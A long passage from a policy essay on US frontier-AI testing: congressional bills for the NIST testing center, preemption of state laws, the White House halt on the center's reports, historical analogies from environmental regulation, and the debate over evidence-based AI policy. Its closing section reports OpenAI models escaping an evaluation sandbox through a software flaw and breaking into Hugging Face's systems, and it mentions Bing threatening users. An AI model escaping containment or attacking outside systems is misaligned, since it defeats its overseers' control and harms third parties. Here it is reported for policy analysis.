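Babin also wanted more money, but he said the committee should authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". He didn't say who might object. The most likely objectors are House leaders, who decide which bills get a vote, and members who dislike new spending. Whoever they were, they could limit the bill without attending the meeting. The episode fits Moe's account quite well, because a sponsor and a chairman both wanted a stronger center but put off asking for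 one. Ordinary uncertainty about the cost could also explain the delay.

The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* lists the other amendments to the bill. By voice vote, members added work on standards for AI agents, which act with little supervision, and research into how models reach their answers. Without a recorded objection, they also told the center to assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, a subject close to recursive self-improvement, one of the risk-focused camp's main fears.

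Foushee proposed adding AI child safety assessments to the bill she was sponsoring, then withdrew the amendment. Lofgren withdrew another, on appropriations and the reimbursement of loans. Members also withdrew amendments to a separate bill on deceptive AI content, including one on checking users' ages and another on sharing screen-time data so that parental controls work across devices. The committee did agree to workshops on the effects of classroom AI, so it didn't avoid the subject of children entirely. Members often withdraw amendments after a promise of later help, so a withdrawal doesn't prove that anyone was hostile. But it avoids a vote, so nobody at this markup had to say whether the center should test how chatbots affect teenagers.

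The clearest case of exclusion concerned a different bill, which would direct NIST to improve the measurement of data centers' energy and water use. Representative Luz Rivas, a Democrat, wanted to amend it to help NIST understand the effects on surrounding communities. She told the committee that the majority had threatened to pull the whole bill if she offered the amendment, though she wasn't sure whether Babin or staff had made that decision. Babin replied that he encouraged robust debate but that nobody should assume the committee would consider an idea just because a member proposed it. Rivas didn't offer the amendment, and the bill passed 34–1.

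Her amendment called only for measurement. Almost everyone accepted counting the gallons of water that a data center uses, but studying how that use affects the neighbours came closer to an argument for restricting construction. Colorado's insurance law, which required only testing and reporting, had divided legislators for a similar reason. But members at the markup did accept alarming subjects such as autonomous AI research, perhaps because studying them would impose no immediate cost on any company.

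### Testing in exchange for preemption

Three weeks earlier, Obernolte and Trahan had released the draft Great American AI Act, which would strengthen the center and preempt state laws on AI development for three years. The draft would give the center $100 million a year, plus any fees it collected, but this money would also support an additional task, so the figure is not directly comparable with the $20 million in the codification bill.

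That job was to license private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would publish a framework for assessing and controlling catastrophic risk. It would then hire a licensed auditor to check whether the framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. The auditor would report to the center and could refer violations, which would carry fines of up to $1 million a day, to the US attorney general. The center could revoke an auditor's license for using obsolete methods or losing its independence, but it would not license the models themselves.

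Under the preemption clause, states could still regulate how people use AI and enforce laws that apply to everyone. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office listed laws the clause would preempt, including frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, as well as California's requirement that developers summarize their training data.

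Preemption would take effect by law before the center offered in exchange could operate, because the center would still need appropriations, staff and a working licensing system. Fees would make the center less dependent on Congress but would not shorten the time it needed to start.

Trahan's office defended the exchange by arguing that the federal government was better able to run rules on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers, and that state attorneys general could still enforce them. The sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, also wrote in an opinion article that policy for a technology like AI could last only if "written by both parties" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

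ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI both support the testing center. ARI's Brad Carson nonetheless called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. ARI also ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but argued that a national standard should offer at least as much protection as the laws it displaces. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that a commission of House Democrats also found the draft inadequate.

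The draft bill also met resistance from the opposite side. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, and the Washington Examiner reported opposition from industry as well as civil society and labor groups. A stronger center thus lost support on both sides once its powers were tied to provisions that one side or the other disliked. The committee members who unanimously passed a powerless center might have split over this one, although they never voted on it.

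On 23 July the sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, with two large changes, according to BillTrack50's summary. The bill would displace state laws on risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting while preserving state authority over consumer protection and children. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Because that power would belong to a political appointee, the center's employees could still test models without deciding whether to suspend or restrict them. ARI assessed the revision in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

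The attack on Hugging Face added urgency but did not produce a quick law. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the bill, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models. *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* (Camden, 2026) reported that a bipartisan group of House members was still pressing for action in mid-September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill that month as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

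The narrower codification bill had not moved far either. In early August, its latest recorded action was still the unanimous committee vote, according to Modern Action. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats take over the majority that month, and some advocates had turned to the next Congress within days of the November election. Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that the industry group Chamber of Progress hoped for more attention to consumer protection. A new majority might restore some of the subjects that dropped out in June, but it would have to deal with a Republican president.

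### A design with compulsion

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a different kind of testing body in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a Department of Energy program that is mandatory for developers whose systems exceed a set amount of computing power. These developers would submit their models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

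Hawley and Blumenthal also presented their program as measurement. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes a secure program to "generate data-driven options for managing emerging risks". According to Congress Docket's summary, one of its purposes is to give Congress empirical data for federal oversight, so that regulation is based on tests. The House codification bill would also produce knowledge about dangerous models, but its approach to using that knowledge is almost the reverse, because no government could regulate a company with information that company had shared.

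The Risk Evaluation Act shows that compulsory testing can attract sponsors from both parties, but wider support is harder to find. Third Way and the conservative group Humans First want mandatory tests, but they are arguing for the principle, and no coalition comparable to the 66 organisations that signed the October 2024 letter has formed around this bill. OpenAI's plan shows that some developers will accept compulsory evaluation if the government can't block a release and federal law overrides state laws. The Act's stated purposes include neither condition. The two senators sponsoring it agree about the danger, whereas the House bill also has supporters who disagree about it.

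### The price of a permanent body

Defenders of a narrow mandate can reply that the alternative is no mandate at all, and the legislative record gives them some support. The bare codification bill won every vote in committee a week after its introduction, while the draft with licensed auditors and fines drew opposition before it was introduced. The president's June 2026 executive order also supports their case, since it explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

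But the center opened in 2023 and survived a change of president without a statute, so the benefit of accepting a narrow mandate would be permanence. Even that would be limited, because the House bill would expire after five years and authorizing $20 million would not oblige Congress to provide it. A unanimous committee vote had also not led to a law by the summer, which suggests that removing every controversial clause is not enough to pass one. Whether removing them is necessary is uncertain, because nobody put the $100 million amendment or the child safety assessments to a vote.

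A better argument for keeping the tests voluntary is that testers may learn more from a willing developer. A developer that trusts them might lend engineers, explain a strange result, or provide a version of the model with its safeguards removed, while one under orders could hand over only what the law required and have lawyers review every answer. Since the most useful tests may be ones that no legislator thought to specify, goodwill can help testers more than a right of access. The House bill's confidentiality clause makes such candour less risky for the developer.

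Aviation offers a precedent for a testing body without enforcement powers. American pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to a program run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. The program depends on being separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which writes and enforces the rules. Pilots still file reports even though aviation law is strict, so the precedent doesn't support leaving enforcement powers out of government altogether.

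But because developers choose what to provide, a voluntary body will learn the least about companies that don't trust it. A mandatory system would set a minimum for every developer, even if they cooperated less willingly. Congress could combine the two by requiring a basic evaluation and protecting anything a company volunteers beyond it. No camp would get everything it wants from that design. Congress would also have to rewrite the House bill's information clause, which currently protects everything a company provides, including facts that a later law might require it to disclose.

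## Who decides what a testing body may publish?

The US center has no statute, so no law requires it to publish anything. The closest thing to an instruction is the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which told the center to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". That wording leaves the decision to whoever controls the center, and in 2026 it was often unclear who that was.

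### The center's year

In April the Washington Post reported that the White House had removed Collin Burns after four days as director. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center. They were Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. The invitation became public only in October, when Reuters relayed a report from the news site The Information. The account comes from one unnamed Commerce official, but if it is right, the White House was helping to run the center about two months before its public reports stopped.

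Chris Fall replaced Burns. In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month the department deleted the part of its website that described the agreements, and Transformer found no explanation.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order directing three other agencies to build classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. The center could continue testing models and working with other agencies, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.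 The Journal's sources also said some officials thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

Senator Budd, a Republican, asked about the halt in June, although the Associated Press dated Congress's first questions to August. He wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross on 26 June, the day after the House Science Committee approved the codification bill, and asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the center's public reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. Lutnick, whose department houses the center, received only a copy of the letter.

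Fall resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head while keeping his other job (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify the changes of director, the deleted web page and the halt to reports. He cited press reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, but he also wrote that Fall had resigned, so his letter is weak evidence that anyone forced Fall out.

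In October The Information described a plan for three senior officials at the center to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In the November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two former government officials described an informal arrangement that sounds looser. Neither account describes a formal transfer of the center.

On 19 November the White House confirmed that Cairncross was leaving. DiMolfetta (2026) described it as a firing in *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say*. In Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026), some sources called the departure amicable, while others said that colleagues had pushed him out because he lacked cyber credentials. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, took over as acting director.

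### Reasons for the halt

The Journal's sources linked the halt to national security. Officials were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A careless report could make such attacks easier by revealing which model is best at breaking into networks or which prompts defeat its safeguards.

A report can leave those details out, however. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarizes an evaluation that Britain's AI Security Institute published of Mythos Preview, an early version of the model. The model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking challenges. In three of ten attempts, it also took over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a person about 20 hours. A company's security staff can judge from these figures how urgently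 they should prepare, but an attacker would learn little about how to carry out the attack.

Security is also a poor reason to withhold findings on censorship, because knowing that a chatbot repeats the Chinese Communist Party's line on Taiwan doesn't help a hacker. Khanna, relying on press reports, complained that such findings had disappeared from the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models. But the center may have stopped running those tests or left them out of reports about cyberattacks.

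The halt has also lasted longer than officials' original explanation implied. They had described it as a pause while they carried out the executive order. The White House declared the order's testing framework complete on 3 August, but three months later the center had not resumed publishing reports. Carrying out an order can take longer than writing its framework, and nobody had announced an end date.

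A White House official gave a different reason for the new reporting line. The official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the center's leaders should be closer to White House decisions on AI. That is plausible, because officials from several offices had competed to influence the June restrictions on Anthropic's models while the center stayed on the margins. Those problems might explain the new reporting line, but they are not a reason for the center to publish less.

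Critics of the new reporting line fear that findings will be altered or muted. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding. There is stronger evidence of muting, because officials did stop the reports, but their motive is uncertain. American developers would presumably welcome more public reports on the weaknesses of Chinese models, and OpenAI had called for a stronger center the week before news of the halt. The halt fits the earlier betting example, in which sceptics who expect bad news try to control the results. It would also fit a struggle among officials for authority, and the Journal called the executive order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

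Others hope that closeness to the president will bring the center prominence and perhaps money. Transformer reported that the center has a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, but even with the loan it has far less money than its British counterpart. The president can ask for more, but Congress would have to provide it.

The argument about prominence is stronger, because officials who work alongside the president's advisers are harder to ignore than the center was in June. But prominence would give the center more influence inside government without giving the public more information. That influence would also depend on personal relationships. Cairncross lost his job less than six weeks after The Information described him as one of the center's two new supervisors, and in October Trump had put a third official, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, in charge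 of coordinating AI policy.

### A framework without a public text

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models was complete. The White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went over it with the industry the next day. Only participating companies will receive the details, three people familiar with the discussions said in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended a meeting on the framework and that the White House announced no agreements afterwards.

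The executive order, which is public, lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop the tests and decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered". According to Budd, the director of the NSA decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, so a company that provides its model could have to wait for permission to see the results.

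There are good reasons to hide part of such a system. If developers know the test questions, they can train a model to answer them, and its score will be a poor measure of its real abilities. A foreign intelligence service could also learn what American officials fear most. These arguments justify secret questions, and perhaps secret thresholds, but they don't explain why the public can't know how long a test lasts in practice, what role the center has, or whether anyone outside government will ever see a result.

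AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* makes the related complaint that the companies under review are the only outsiders who can read the rules. The Next Web called the framework a "de facto gating mechanism" that companies cannot publicly challenge. Companies can still refuse to take part, but a developer that watched the Commerce Department restrict Anthropic's models in June might hesitate to do so.

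The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked who would do the work. The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Some people who could answer such questions were at the NIST center, which had experience testing frontier models but no longer published reports on them.

A lawsuit to obtain the framework has so far failed. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the secrecy by early September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Cairncross, who had helped order the halt in the center's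 reports, ran that office for most of the year.

### What developers control

Even if the White House lifted every restriction, the center would still depend on companies to lend it unreleased models. A developer that agrees to lend one also decides which version to lend and for how long.

The version tested can change the result completely. Anthropic first gave Mythos to a limited group of organisations and then, in June, released a public version with more safeguards. Testing the first version measures what the model can do, while testing the second measures what an ordinary user can get it to do. The second result is useful, but it tells us much less about what would happen if someone stole the model or found a way around the safeguards. A developer that submitted only the public version might get a reassuring report without doing anything dishonest.

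Testing time matters for a similar reason. Mythos Preview took over the British institute's simulated network in three of ten attempts. If each attempt had a 30 percent chance of success, a tester with time for only two would have had a 49 percent chance of seeing both fail. The tester might then have reported that the model could not complete the attack.

Developers also publish some of the testers' findings in the documents they release with new models. Transformer compared these documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the US center. The center may have found nothing new, it may have passed on its findings privately, or the companies may have left them out. Readers can't tell which, because the companies decide what goes into these documents and the center was not publishing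 its own account.

The government has some power over developers as well. This spring the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, which 50 already had, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI. Companies may volunteer for testing partly to stay on good terms with officials who have this power. But it belongs to the White House and the Commerce Department's leaders, and the testers can't use it to demand a better version of a model or another two weeks to test it.

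None of this applies to models with public weights, which may be why Chinese models are so prominent in the center's public work. In November 2025 CAISI, as the center was then called, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and found it the most capable Chinese model so far, though behind the leading American ones. The evaluations that Budd and Khanna named in their letters were also all of Chinese models. Some American readers may therefore have learned more from their government about foreign models than about the ones they use at work.

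### What still appears in public

The halt was less complete than some press accounts suggest. In July, more than a month after the Journal's story, NIST's website carried UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered Moonshot's next model. The testers found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gave it initial access. Neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, could complete the hardest kind of software exploit, while the leading American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The assessment also included CAISI's chart of American and Chinese progress in cyber skills since early 2025.

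The government published evidence that American models are good at hacking, at least in a report that showed China was behind. Officials may have approved it because the comparison was flattering, or they may have had little choice because the British could have published their own results.

Companies can also publish work they do with the center. On 28 October Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve both good and bad purposes. Scale developed it under a research agreement with the center announced in February 2025. A Scale executive said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, while the best answered about two-thirds correctly. Models usually answered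 even the questions they identified as possibly dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

DualChem is a sensible way to publish a worrying result, because Scale described the danger but held back the questions. It is also evidence against the idea that chemical and biological risks are too sensitive for public reports. But readers have to take more on trust than they would with a government report. Scale builds evaluations for public and private customers, and a Scale executive told FedScoop that the company could repeat the exercise in any area the government cared about.

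Britain's institute published more under its own name. Besides the Mythos Preview evaluation, AISI released results in July for two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It explained why it had chosen them and how its tests worked, from narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty to long attacks on simulated networks. It also said it would test Kimi K3 the same way once Moonshot released the weights. The institute doesn't publish all its results right away, since the July report also drew on internal tests from 2025.

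The comparison helps separate the center's dependence on government from its dependence on companies. The British institute is also part of a government and relies on many of the same companies for voluntary access. Its larger budget and staff would explain why it has published more, but not why the American center suddenly stopped in June. More likely, officials in Washington ordered the halt and British ministers gave no similar order, though a future British government could.

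### A secure center and a quiet one

In July Transformer judged that the center was sidelined but not under threat. The center kept its appropriation and went on testing models, and the codification bill had just cleared committee. Broad support probably helped, but the administration also had its own uses for the center, including a role in the August framework. There is no sign that anyone tried to close the center, so the strength of that support is hard to measure.

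The support did less for the center's reports. Budd and Khanna objected separately and for somewhat different reasons, and Protect Democracy went to court over a different set of documents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's latest joint funding letter dates from April, before the halt, so the alliance has not yet had to decide whether to ask for publication as well as money. Its members may not agree, because accountability groups need public reports far more than security officials or developers do. If the next letter made publication a condition of more funding, it would show that the supporters value the center's public reporting more than their record suggests.

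Putting the center into law might not be enough to restore its reports. The law requires the Pentagon's weapons-testing office to post online the annual reports it sends to Congress, but the office stopped releasing them to the public in 2026, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross protested that publication helps get dangerous defects fixed before they injure or kill service members. They could at least cite a law that the office was ignoring, but Khanna had none to cite and could only ask the Commerce Secretary for his reasons.

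## Does measurement prepare the way for rules or delay them?

Some supporters of AI testing expect it to lead to a law, and others expect it to make one unnecessary. Congress has funded measurement instead of regulation before, so there is some evidence about who tends to be right. If measurement prepares the way for rules, we would expect it to give government the knowledge and trained staff to write them. If it delays rules, we would expect legislators to use it as a substitute for regulation and a reason to tell critics to wait.

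When a law follows years of research, the research may have prepared the way for the law or delayed it, and nobody can rerun the history without the research to see whether the law would have come sooner. Better evidence comes from why people backed the research, what ended the wait, and how regulators used the results. American environmental policy offers three cases.

### Air pollution, 1955 to 1970

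Smog killed 20 people in Donora, Pennsylvania, in October 1948, and a fog in London killed more than 3,000 in December 1952. These disasters helped persuade Congress to pass its first air pollution law, according to *Origins of the Clean Air Act* (Ahlers, 2015). *Public Law 159* (U.S. Congress, 1955) authorized up to $5 million a year (roughly $40 million in 2014 dollars) for five years of research and technical help. The Surgeon General could study a local problem if state or local officials asked, but he couldn't make a factory clean up.

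The sponsors included Senators Thomas Kuchel of California and Homer Capehart of Indiana (Van Wicklen 2023, *Congress Passes the Air Pollution Control Act*). Ahlers says their approach was modest because scientists knew little about which pollutants caused which harms, and because Congress regarded air pollution as the business of states and cities. A research law suited people who feared federal power because it left the states in charge.

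Arthur Flemming, who became secretary of health, education and welfare in 1958, wanted to give the federal government more authority. His bill died in committee in late 1960, and The Detroit Bureau blames a southern Democrat who defended states' rights. That objection had nothing to do with a lack of data, so the research program probably didn't hold up a stronger law.

Congress added powers gradually. The Clean Air Act of 1963 provided $95 million over three years, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Clean Air Acts 1955-1990*. The Act also required the department to publish "criteria", summaries of the harm scientists expected from a pollutant at different concentrations. In 1964 a Senate subcommittee report declared that equipment for cleaning car exhaust had "passed the research stage", according to the University of Delaware Library. Congress authorized federal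 standards for new cars the next year.

In 1967, research looked more like a way to delay rules. President Johnson wanted national emission limits for particular industries, but a Senate subcommittee rejected them, and Congress ordered a study of them instead. The bill also increased funding for research into cheaper ways to clean emissions. According to the Byrd Center's *West Virginians Lead the Fight to Prevent Air Pollution*, critics called this a favor to coal, which dominated the economy of the committee chairman's home state.

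Americans held the first Earth Day in April 1970, and by the end of the year Congress, under public pressure, had required the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national air quality standards. Ahlers argues that this pressure explains why Congress acted and that the earlier laws explain how it put the act together. EPA based its standards on the kind of criteria that the government had been compiling since 1963, and according to a textbook that Ahlers quotes, the health department had already formulated the first standards. The federal air pollution office had also begun as a research body and gained regulatory powers during the 1960s, although it made little effective use of them.

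This is good evidence that measurement can prepare the way for rules. But Congress didn't always wait for research. It told car makers to cut three pollutants by 90 percent within about five years, whether or not anyone had the technology. New cars met the standards in 1981.

A later part of the same story fits the delay hypothesis better. The 1970 law told EPA to identify and regulate especially hazardous pollutants, but in 20 years the agency identified only eight. In 1990 Congress listed 189 itself, but it let EPA regulate power plants only after studying the danger and finding that regulation was "appropriate and necessary". EPA made that finding in 2000. The next administration reversed it, a court struck down the reversal, and EPA issued the standards in 2012. The study had supported regulation, but because the law also required a formal finding, a hostile administration could hold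 up the standards by reversing that finding.

### Acid rain, 1980 to 1990

Coal-burning power plants release sulfur dioxide, which can travel hundreds of miles and fall as acid rain or snow. In 1980 Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), which gave several agencies ten years to study the causes and effects and recommend what to do.

Riordan, who managed part of the research for EPA, describes what followed in *Acid Deposition*. In 1982 members of Congress from New England, New York, Minnesota and Wisconsin wanted power plants to reduce their emissions. President Reagan and members from midwestern coal states objected to a cost that might reach $4 billion a year, and said they needed more research before deciding. Many scientists had already concluded that acid deposition had helped acidify several hundred lakes. Nobody could say how many others were at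 risk, because researchers had mostly sampled places with a known problem.

Talks with Canada on a treaty broke down over similar questions. Canadian scientists wanted to recommend a limit of 20 kilograms of sulfate per hectare per year, because they had found no acid lakes below that level. The Americans cited evidence from Norway and Sweden that lakes could become acidic at 10 kilograms, and wanted to estimate the damage at a range of levels instead. Their position was scientifically reasonable, but it was also convenient for a government that didn't want a target.

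Supporters of controls would accept research in place of action on three conditions. Opponents had to explain why each gap in knowledge mattered to the decision, the research plans had to offer a reasonable prospect of greatly reducing the uncertainty within five to ten years, and the government had to provide the money. The government met the last condition, raising spending from $17.4 million in fiscal 1982 to $85.7 million in fiscal 1987, according to *Acid Rain* (1987), a review by GAO, Congress's investigative agency. Reason's *No Pap* (1990) put the cost for the whole decade at $500 million.

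The program was slow to answer the questions. Its first overall assessment was due in 1985 but came out in late 1987, after a new research director rewrote it, according to Kulp in *Acid Rain*. The annual reports were six to 13 months late. They made no policy recommendations because officials thought the science was still too uncertain. NAPAP also cut back its work on economic effects, although the law required that work and the dispute in Congress was largely about cost. GAO concluded that legislators would have to weigh the risk of damage against the risk of wasting money, whatever the researchers found.

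A change of president did more than the research to end the wait. George H. W. Bush had promised in 1988 to be "the environmental president", and his advisers took up a proposal to let power companies trade permits to emit sulfur dioxide. Congress included the trading system in the Clean Air Act Amendments of November 1990, aiming to halve emissions.

NAPAP's final conclusions came very late in this process, but before it ended. Reason described the definitive report as already delivered in June 1990 and said it contained something to upset everyone. The researchers blamed industrial pollution for most of the acidity in eastern lakes and streams, but they found that only 4 percent of the lakes they sampled were acidic, and they found no evidence of damage to crops. Congress passed the law anyway. The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* nevertheless treats the 1990 amendments as the program's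 legacy, and a decade of federal research may well have kept attention on the issue.

Acid rain is a clearer case of delay than air pollution, since opponents of controls openly argued for research first. But they may have had the votes to block a law anyway, in which case the research was more an excuse for the delay than its cause. Measurement also continued after the 1990 law, which required NAPAP to report on the costs, benefits and effectiveness of the new controls, according to its *National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program Report to Congress*.

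### Climate research since 1990

Congress passed the Global Change Research Act unanimously in 1990. The act coordinates climate research across federal agencies and requires an assessment for the president and Congress at least every four years. Roger Pielke Jr., who wrote his doctoral thesis on the act, lists its supporters' motives in *Trump Comes for Climate Research* (The Honest Broker, 2025). Scientists expected more money, and the White House budget office wanted more control over fast-growing spending. Democrats hoped the research would stimulate action on climate, while Republicans saw it as a substitute for action.

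Of the three cases, this one most resembles the alliance behind AI testing, and the Republicans were right for a long time. After 13 years, Pielke and Daniel Sarewitz judged that the winners were the scientists and the Republicans who preferred research to energy policy. They thought the program had little potential to meet decision makers' needs but could reinforce "continued lack of action". *Usable information for policy* (Pielke 1995) had already found that the White House committee in charge failed to provide the usable information the law demanded, which was one reason the committee was replaced in 1994.

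The program has produced only five assessments in 35 years, and Pielke says Congress never seemed much bothered by the delays. If legislators had been waiting for the results before acting, they would presumably have complained.

But better reports might not have produced a law either. By the early 21st century, Republican politicians were expected to oppose any regulation of greenhouse gases, and they blocked legislation, according to a history from the American Institute of Physics. The research did eventually contribute to regulation through the Clean Air Act of 1970, which requires EPA to act if it finds that a pollutant endangers the public. EPA made that finding for greenhouse gases in 2009, based partly on the program's assessments.

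In the air pollution and climate cases, regulators used the measurements because a statute specified what to do with the results. The US center for AI testing has no regulator to act on its findings, and the House codification bill would restrict how a regulator could use information from developers.

### The argument over evidence-based AI policy

AI researchers disagree about what government should do while evidence is scarce. The disagreement became public in 2024 over California's SB 1047. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who later supported the bill to codify the US center, opposed SB 1047, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and said that California's approach had to be based on empirical evidence.

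That year Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, the forerunner of a 2025 *Science* article by Bommasani and others. They argued that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before government adopts "highly committal" policy. They wanted research on how much danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology, and an advance plan for responding to different conditions. The *Science* article also discusses how policy can speed up the production of evidence.

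Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence makes the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others. A clean record is weak evidence that a disaster won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

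Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation. They also complain that the 2024 article did not list the business affiliations of five of its 17 authors. Undisclosed affiliations are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute its argument.

Casper and colleagues base their own proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because compulsory registration, risk assessments and incident reports would supply the missing evidence.

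The two sides therefore agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Both want government to encourage testing, incident reporting and monitoring, and both would hold the most restrictive rules to a higher standard than a reporting requirement. They differ mainly over compulsion. Casper and colleagues want the law to make developers hand over information, whereas the 2024 article called for similar measures without specifying the role of regulators. Neither side says how bad a test result would have to be before government should restrict a model, and a trigger would need to include that threshold.

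Developers could object that process rules would lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that if that happened, it would be because the information the process rules produced had persuaded policymakers. This is the preparation hypothesis, and acid rain is an awkward case for it, because Congress acted when the findings were less alarming than many environmentalists had expected.

Casper and colleagues also checked six countries and the European Union for 15 policies that would help to produce evidence, including a public AI governance institute. In February 2025 Britain, Canada and the United States each had an institute and none of the other 14 policies in force. The EU had an institute, plus eight of the other policies in full and five in part. A government can evidently set up a testing body alone or alongside binding rules. Seven cases are too few to show whether the institutes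 made other policies more or less likely.

California later moved from evidence to a rule fairly quickly. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom had requested, set out principles for governing frontier models. That September the state enacted a law that makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law mostly regulates process and is milder than SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed. Because of the call for evidence, supporters of SB 1047 thus had to wait a year and give up some of its provisions, but they did get a law. The evidence came from a group of academics, not a public testing body.

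### After the attack on Hugging Face

The attack of July 2026 began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, according to the company's technical report. The models ran in a "sandbox" meant to isolate them from the internet, and OpenAI had disabled some safeguards so that the results would show their full ability. Agents had been using an internal software repository to communicate with one another since May. In July they exploited a previously unknown flaw in the repository, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems as a byproduct of trying to solve the test problems. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was responsible for much of the activity.

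The US center had little chance of catching this because developers mostly give it access to models they plan to release, and the danger arose in a company's own test of a model it kept internal. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first treated the attack mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks.

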